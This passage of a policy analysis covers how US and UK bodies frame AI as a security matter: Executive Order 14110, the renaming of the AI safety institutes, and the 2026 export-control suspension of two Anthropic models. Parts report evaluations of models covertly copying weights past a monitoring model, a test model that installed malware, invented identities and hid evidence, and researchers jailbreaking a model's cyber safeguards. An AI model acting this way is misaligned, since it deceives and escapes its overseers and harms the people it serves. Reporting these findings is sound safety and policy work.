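Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells measured this difference in 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with about 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

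They mainly compare a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. They also give figures for a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.

| Share of all codings in the document | Commission report | Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service report |
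|---|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% | 43.7% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% | not given |
| Adversary | 5.5% | not given | 6.21% |
| Risk | not given | 42.24% | not given |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the commission's report as threat-based and the order as mainly risk-based. The report refers to China 696 times. The codes that appear together across the sample also support the classification. "Regulation" appears 457 times, 66 of them alongside "risk" and one alongside "adversary". "Militarization" appears 575 times, 18 of them alongside "adversary". The code "threat" is less useful for telling the two framings apart. "Militarization" appears 11 times with "threat" and 27 times with "risk", but "risk" is about three times as common as "threat" overall.

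### What the coding can bear

The sample included government texts only if they explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Only two of the 25 texts read as normal politics, but because of this selection, the sample cannot show how often the US government treats AI as an ordinary matter. It can still show that official texts on security differ from one another.

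Part of that difference comes from each document's purpose. According to the preface of the commission's *Final Report*, Congress asked the commission how AI could serve the country's "national security and defense needs", so the report could hardly avoid discussing the armed forces. An executive order instructs departments, so it contains many rules. The Congressional Research Service has no military role, but its report has by far the highest share of "militarization", more because of the report's subject than the service's mandate.

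The documents also differ greatly in length. They include a 22-word statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, on the risk of extinction, as well as very long official reports. Shares within each document adjust for length, but totals for the whole sample do not. The article reports no check of whether a second person would have coded the same passages the same way.

It is also unclear which commission report the figures describe. The article's reference list cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019), which names China about six times in its first nine pages. A library catalogue lists it at 96 pages, 27 of them references, so 696 mentions would average more than seven per page. The final report of March 2021, at 751 pages, fits much better, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore probably coded that one. The date matters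 because one of their two explanations depends on who was president.

### The agency's mandate or the president's party

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an agency's mandate shapes its language, so that defence and security bodies write about adversaries while civilian departments write about risks to manage. They also suggest that the party in power matters, since most threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call the evidence on party inconclusive.

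Their main comparison is between a security commission created under Trump and a White House order signed by Biden. Because both the type of body and the president changed, the comparison cannot show which one caused the difference in vocabulary. A better test would compare similar documents from one agency before and after a change of president.

Other evidence gives some support to the mandate explanation. The researchers themselves read Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government as mostly concerned with indirect consequences, much like Biden's later order. The commission delivered its final report about six weeks into Biden's presidency, and its chair and vice chair described it as bipartisan. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* reported that the findings matched a view already common among senior Democrats and Republicans.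 In November 2024, with Biden still in office, another body that advises Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), SpaceNews reported.

The technology had also changed. In 2019 the commission set aside AGI, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, and concentrated on "narrow" systems built for particular tasks. Biden signed the order 11 months after the release of ChatGPT, and its reporting rules dealt with general-purpose models. This change may explain some of the difference in vocabulary, regardless of mandate or party.

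### Humanity or the "free world"

Most of the scientific and technical texts in the sample present humanity as the referent object. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of catastrophic risks and called for international governance in statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify these statements as risk-based macrosecuritisation, and the Center for AI Safety's statement, which puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as threat-based. They group the Dialogues' statements with the work of US organisations, but the statements are weak evidence about specifically American thinking.

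Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He writes that China could catch up by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms.

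Aschenbrenner's essay is a clear securitising move. The referent object is the "free world", whose "very survival will be at stake", and the adversary is the Chinese Communist Party. In *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no startup could handle superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner also fears disasters that would affect everyone, including new biological weapons and AI systems that people cannot control. He proposes an American lead large enough to allow a pause of perhaps six months for safety work. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because each side would fear that the other was about to break it. Futerman (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, objects that a government that believes its survival depends on supremacy will race even without a real competitor, and will be reluctant to give up its lead for the sake of caution.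 Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the essay similarly, though not entirely independently, since they thank Futerman for comments on their work.

Both writers find support in nuclear history. Aschenbrenner points to the non-proliferation system, which American power underwrote, and Futerman points to the failed attempts in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control. Neither example shows whether a government leading in AI would slow down.

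### Alarming language and ordinary budgets

The commission's final report expresses as much alarm about China as Aschenbrenner's essay, but it recommends much more conventional measures. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired the commission, and Robert Work, its vice chair, wrote that America "must win" the AI competition with China. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they also said they had a duty to convince the leaders of the US government.

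The commission wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, a Digital Service Academy to train staff, $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing. It modelled the spending on President Eisenhower's interstate highway programme. It also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI by 2025. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission did not want to end all research collaboration or technology trade with China.

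Congress could debate and fund nearly all of this in the usual way. According to the final report's preface, Congress had already adopted some of the commission's recommendations in the defence act for 2021. An important audience therefore accepted at least part of the argument, but the result was legislation and spending. The report's language is strongly securitised, but its measures are much less so.

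### A reporting duty under a defence statute

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used calmer language but relied on more unusual powers. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such dangers were models helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

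Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to three things:

- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in China's draft export rules;
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations;
- computing clusters in a single data centre, linked by fast networks, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The last figure, 10²⁰ operations per second, is the combined maximum speed of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the chip speed that the law firm Morrison Foerster cites in *The AI Executive Order*. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at their theoretical maximum.

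Developers had to describe their training activities, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and report the results of safety tests. Owners of clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order did not require permission to train or release a model.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that such reporting fits easily within normal politics, as it does in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Their argument is convincing about what companies had to do, but less so about the legal basis. Aircraft makers and drug companies report under laws that legislatures passed for those industries. Congress had passed no comparable law for AI, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described as a 73-year-old national security law. The order justified this by the need for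 a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence.

Critics objected to this step. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) described a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against what it called "emergency powers". The administration replied that the danger to national security justified using the Act. The Mercatus Center pointed to a mismatch between the order's broad concern with social harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, and the Cold War statute behind its reporting rules.

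The Act's powers vary widely in strength. As Lawfare explains, Biden used Title VII, which lets the government gather information, rather than Title I, the Act's main power to compel companies. Congress had renewed the Act many times. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranks it among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI, along with some that have little to do with defence, such as consumer protection law.

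The duty was therefore a modest use of a security statute, well short of a classical emergency measure, but it bypassed the debate in Congress that a new law on AI reporting would have required. The audience that gave Biden this power was Congress, which had approved the Act for other purposes, in some cases decades earlier.

Other parts of section 4.2 are harder to describe as normal politics. In them, Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks, and requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to check their customers' identities. He based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. In its covering letter to Congress (2023), the White House cited an "unusual and extraordinary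 threat" to the country.

This passage names an adversary, "foreign malicious cyber actors", and invokes emergency powers, so it is threat-based by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's definition. A count of codes across the whole order gives it little weight because the order also has many pages on testing, workers, privacy and civil rights. Even under this passage, the department had to propose regulations first, which is slower and more open than an emergency decree.

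Because the reporting duty rested on an executive order, Trump could end it in January 2025 without asking Congress, but the legal precedent for applying the Defense Production Act to AI survived. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, probably under Title I, according to Lawfare. Biden's order had made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, according to the same analysis. The order's framing was mostly risk-based, but it had made the Act easier to use in a confrontation.

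### Several objects in one order

The order regulated more than large models. According to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, it applied mainly to the government itself.

| Object | What the order required or promised | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Large models and computing clusters | Reports from developers and owners | Defense Production Act |
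| Foreign customers' access to American computing | Proposed rules on reporting and identity checks | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Uses in sectors such as health, finance and housing | Enforcement of existing consumer protections; new safeguards where appropriate | Agencies' existing powers |
| AI in critical infrastructure | Annual risk assessments and safety guidelines | Agencies' existing powers |
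| Federal agencies' own AI | Staff training, risk management and trials of AI for finding software flaws | The president's authority over the executive branch |

The "market-liberal" label that Guo and Zhang give the United States fits the provisions on sectors, which left much to existing regulators, but not the reporting duty, which applied to a model because of its size and capabilities, whatever industry later used it. The duty resembles the EU's rules for models with systemic risk in that respect. The rules on foreign customers instead concerned who could use American computing power.

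The two vocabularies and the several objects are evidence against explaining American policy by a single national logic. Friedland and Alford's original theory can accommodate them because it allows for conflicting logics within a society. Guo and Zhang's version assigns one logic to each country, so it cannot easily explain why the commission and the White House described the danger so differently.

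A defender of the national explanation could point out that both bodies wanted the United States to lead in AI, and that the order promised to address risks "without unduly reducing its benefits". A shared national outlook may well limit what American officials are willing to propose, but it does not explain why, within those limits, a developer had to report a model while a cloud company would have to identify a customer.

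A simpler explanation for this difference is existing law. The Defense Production Act let the government demand information from companies, the emergency powers law dealt with foreign threats, and the president could instruct federal agencies directly. Without a new statute on AI, Biden had to divide the problem into parts that these older powers covered. Agency mandates do not fully explain the difference, because one department, Commerce, was responsible for voluntary testing guidelines, compulsory reports on models and the proposed checks on foreign customers.

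## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes in 2025

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both continued to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Each renaming allows a comparison within a single organisation, whereas a security commission and a White House may describe AI differently simply because they are different bodies. If the framing matters, the institutes' tests, partners or publications should have changed after the renaming. The comparison is imperfect because the models were also improving quickly and the United States had a new president.

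### What the two governments announced

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to that day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

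In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and an explicit exclusion. He also spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", a threat-based framing that names no country. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented control of the risks as a condition for economic growth.

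The government did not ask for any new powers. Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. A minister can rename a unit in this way without an audience accepting a claim about survival, so the renaming was at most a change of vocabulary inside the government, not a completed securitisation.

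The American announcement dropped "safety" without putting "security" in its place. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Most of the tasks Lutnick then gave CAISI nonetheless concerned national security. CAISI was to:

- test for "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
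- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the international competition;
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- defend American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards.

The American mandate is therefore more threat-based than the British one, even though only the British name contains "security". It also gives the organisation a commercial role, as the industry's main point of contact in the government. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) contrasts this role with the earlier institute's mission to work with academia and civil society as well as companies.

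### British research before and after

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for early tests: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. It stated that both safety and security were in scope. The table compares those priorities with the six risk domains in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, three months after the renaming.

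| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of dual-use capabilities | A domain of its own |
| Biology and chemistry | Part of dual-use capabilities | A domain of its own, with details withheld |
| Other crime | Not a separate subject | A domain of its own |
| Loss of control | One of the four priorities | A domain of its own, called "autonomous systems" |
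| Manipulation of people | Under dual-use capabilities and societal impacts | A domain of its own, called "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | Under societal impacts, with privacy and trust in institutions | A domain of its own, called "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Under societal impacts | No domain of its own |

Before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute had appointed the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead its research on societal impacts. The renamed institute still covered some of that subject in its domains on human influence and societal resilience, but it clearly dropped bias and added crime.

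Loss of control became, if anything, a more prominent concern. In 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had called it the most unlikely but extreme risk. By the time of the 2025 agenda, AISI had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The researchers break this ability down into smaller ones and test each in a simulated environment. In one task, a model has to complete a legitimate job while copying out another model's weights without a second model noticing. Testing the smaller abilities separately can reveal progress towards a dangerous ability before any model has all the parts.

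The alignment team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, and works on the problem of systems that pursue harmful actions outside human control. In a post on the agenda, AISI warned that no known technical remedy remains reliable beyond artificial general intelligence. The institute also funds outside research on the problem. In *Our priority research areas*, it asks applicants how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them. Two years earlier, researchers would have called the same questions "AI safety". According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the funders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has kept "safety" in its name.

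Closer ties with security agencies contributed to AISI's tests for cyberattacks. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify plausible attacks and the skills a model would need for them, then runs more than 80 automated tests. These can underestimate what a skilled attacker would achieve, so specialists also prompt the model themselves to look for the limits of its abilities.

Tests for criminal misuse were simpler. Working with other parts of government, AISI wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high score means a model is willing to help. To find out whether that help would make a real criminal more successful, AISI planned to compare people who use a model with people who use only internet search.

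Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported on the UK institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, released in December 2025 and based on two years of tests. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier. Testers needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in earlier models, but several hours in later ones. These trends span the renaming, which suggests that the institute continued its main measurements.

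### CAISI and models from "adversaries"

The American institute began its tests under President Biden. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described non-binding agreements that gave the institute access to the two companies' models before and after release. CAISI renegotiated these agreements to match Lutnick's instructions. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations. Developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allowed tests in classified environments.

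The more distinctive part of the new mandate was testing foreign models. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It covered capability, cost and security, and also examined how often the models' answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Some of these tests would be useful whoever made the model. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email, for example, needs to know whether a stranger's message can hijack the agent. Tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives or hidden backdoors, however, are based on suspicion of the developer's government. They are partly about the model and partly about its country of origin, and the comparison with American models also measures the American lead.

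The same answer can pass in China and fail in the United States. A reply about Taiwan that helps a chatbot obtain its Chinese filing number could count as foreign influence in an American evaluation. This supports Guo and Zhang's claim that governments can't simply accept each other's results, but the support is limited to political content, since both governments would have reason to worry about a model that helps someone make a nerve agent.

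CAISI can test many Chinese models without permission because their developers publish the weights. It depends on developers' voluntary cooperation to test closed American models, which are generally more capable.

### What a test result can lead to

Neither institute can license a model or stop its release. The British founding paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" and left release decisions to others. Institute researchers report weaknesses to the developer, which may fix them, and brief other parts of government. In the United States, no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026).

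AISI and CAISI test models but have no rules to enforce, unlike the EU's AI Office or China's CAC. Renaming the two institutes therefore could not change any company's legal duties.

The institutes' influence depends on their access, their expertise and whether people in power want their advice. Transformer found that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's contribution, since CAISI can report privately or in classified form. Transformer also pointed out that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and closer links with government. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

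### Narrowing, relabelling or correction

Critics saw the new names as narrowing the field, and Britain's exclusion of bias directly supports this view. In the United States, bias began losing its place before the renaming, while Biden was still president. Oduro attended the November 2023 workshop where NIST, the US institute's parent agency, began planning the institute. NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.

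The American programme still addresses bias, but the meaning of the term has changed. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cited a Wired report that officials had told staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in models. NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, still has a group on bias. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the group works with an intelligence research agency on flaws such as misinformation and leaks, so that analysts can use language models. This work does little to help job applicants rejected by biased models.

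The exclusion of bias from the British institute's remit would matter less if other bodies studied it. The 2023 paper named several that already studied such harms, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute. But they lack AISI's early access to unreleased models, so testing for bias before release may still suffer.

Others described the change as mainly a new label. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The research on loss of control and the surviving agreements with developers support this reading.

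The evidence that the new name protected the budget is weaker. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years. The name may have saved it from cuts, or Congress may have simply repeated the old figure. The name did not protect the organisation from political pressure either. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of the appointment.

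British ministers presented the change as a correction towards the gravest risks, and a later test showed that those risks were serious. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described an AISI test in which Anthropic's Mythos, without being told to, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to win people's approval, and disguised the evidence. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. But the institute had already prioritised deception and loss of control in 2023, so the result supports the old remit as much as the new one. Fraud and embezzlement, which the renaming brought in, are serious crimes but not the gravest dangers from AI.

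The British renaming was mostly a change of label, although the institute did narrow its work on bias and expand into crime. The American renaming is harder to judge, because the greatest change in CAISI's work came a year later and concerned publication.

### Secrecy and access in 2026

In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order on testing models before release. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of these officials, and that CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. Officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Outside researchers could no longer check new results or compare them with a developer's own.

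By November the organisation had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An order signed in September had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one for the time being, so this change was only in wording.

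ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this arrangement might lead to findings being suppressed or altered, while others hoped it would bring the centre more influence and money. CAISSI had no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British AISI's. Transformer had earlier put CAISSI's funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and AISI's at almost six times as much. A bill to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year passed the House science committee unanimously in June.

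AISI had far more money but still depended on American consent. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, though AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

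On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quoted his caution about relying "on someone else's technology". In the dispute, access to a model counted as a security asset, even between close allies looking for the same dangers.

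Britain has brought loss of control into cybersecurity policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that ministers would amend a bill on cyber resilience to cover loss-of-control risks, with provisions for reporting serious incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre will work on containing AI agents that misbehave. A law on protecting essential services can deal with damage from an escaped agent whether or not anyone intended the damage. If Parliament passes the amendments, they will create legal duties, which neither the institute's founding in 2023 nor its renaming in 2025 did.

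### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", which probably made it easier for members to agree on.

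The network's membership did not change. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the United States as a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026. The members had just completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covered topics such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. This is modest evidence against strict incommensurability, since institutes with different names and mandates could agree on how to run a test. However, the guidance doesn't oblige any member to accept another's results, and China's absence means that the hardest case has not been tested.

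Several members of the testing network still use "safety" in their names, without any obvious effect on cooperation. Australia's AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with Britain's AISI in May 2026 that covers AI-enabled cyberattacks. Britain and Canada had announced a "Science of AI Safety Partnership" in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* replaced it in October 2026. The new partnership includes continued work on evaluations, possible staff exchanges, and the sharing of sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Most members of the testing network do not belong to that alliance.

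## The US suspension of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has no power to stop a company from releasing a model, but the department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

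### A voluntary preview

In April, Anthropic had already chosen to limit an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations, which used it under a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that White House officials who had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails were now considering checks on new models before release.

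President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns cybersecurity. Agencies must strengthen the defences of their own systems, for example, and the Treasury must help set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3 deals with new models:

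- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities.
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners.

Developers take part voluntarily, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department demanded a licence under one of those laws.

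### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and gave a small group of Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

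*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the following 24 hours as a scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm a similar report when a House committee asked about it in July. S&P Global (2026) quoted him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

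The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the main demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence to provide the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and believed the order was a misunderstanding.

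### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. They allow the Commerce Department to send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one to cover every foreign national.

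Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but restricted citizens of every other country too. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either covers ordinary use of a model. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

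The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by "distillation", in which they ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. The Harvard analysis compares this with reverse engineering. A determined programmer can partly reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests arguing instead that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to prove that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

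In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough. No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers.

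### How the suspension ended

Mythos 5 returned first, after Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic could provide it without a licence to the organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

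In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models with advanced abilities relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

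Lutnick then announced on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Less than a month earlier, the president had stated in his order that he did not intend to create an approval system. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

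### Was there a good security reason?

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 differed from it mainly in its safeguards, so a serious weakness in them could have given a hostile intelligence service the same abilities. Officials who hear of a possible weakness cannot immediately know how serious it is, and describing it in public might help attackers. Unlike a shutdown, which can be reversed after two weeks, an attack on a hospital or power grid may do permanent damage.

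David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made a similar case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern or been a disproportionate response, but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

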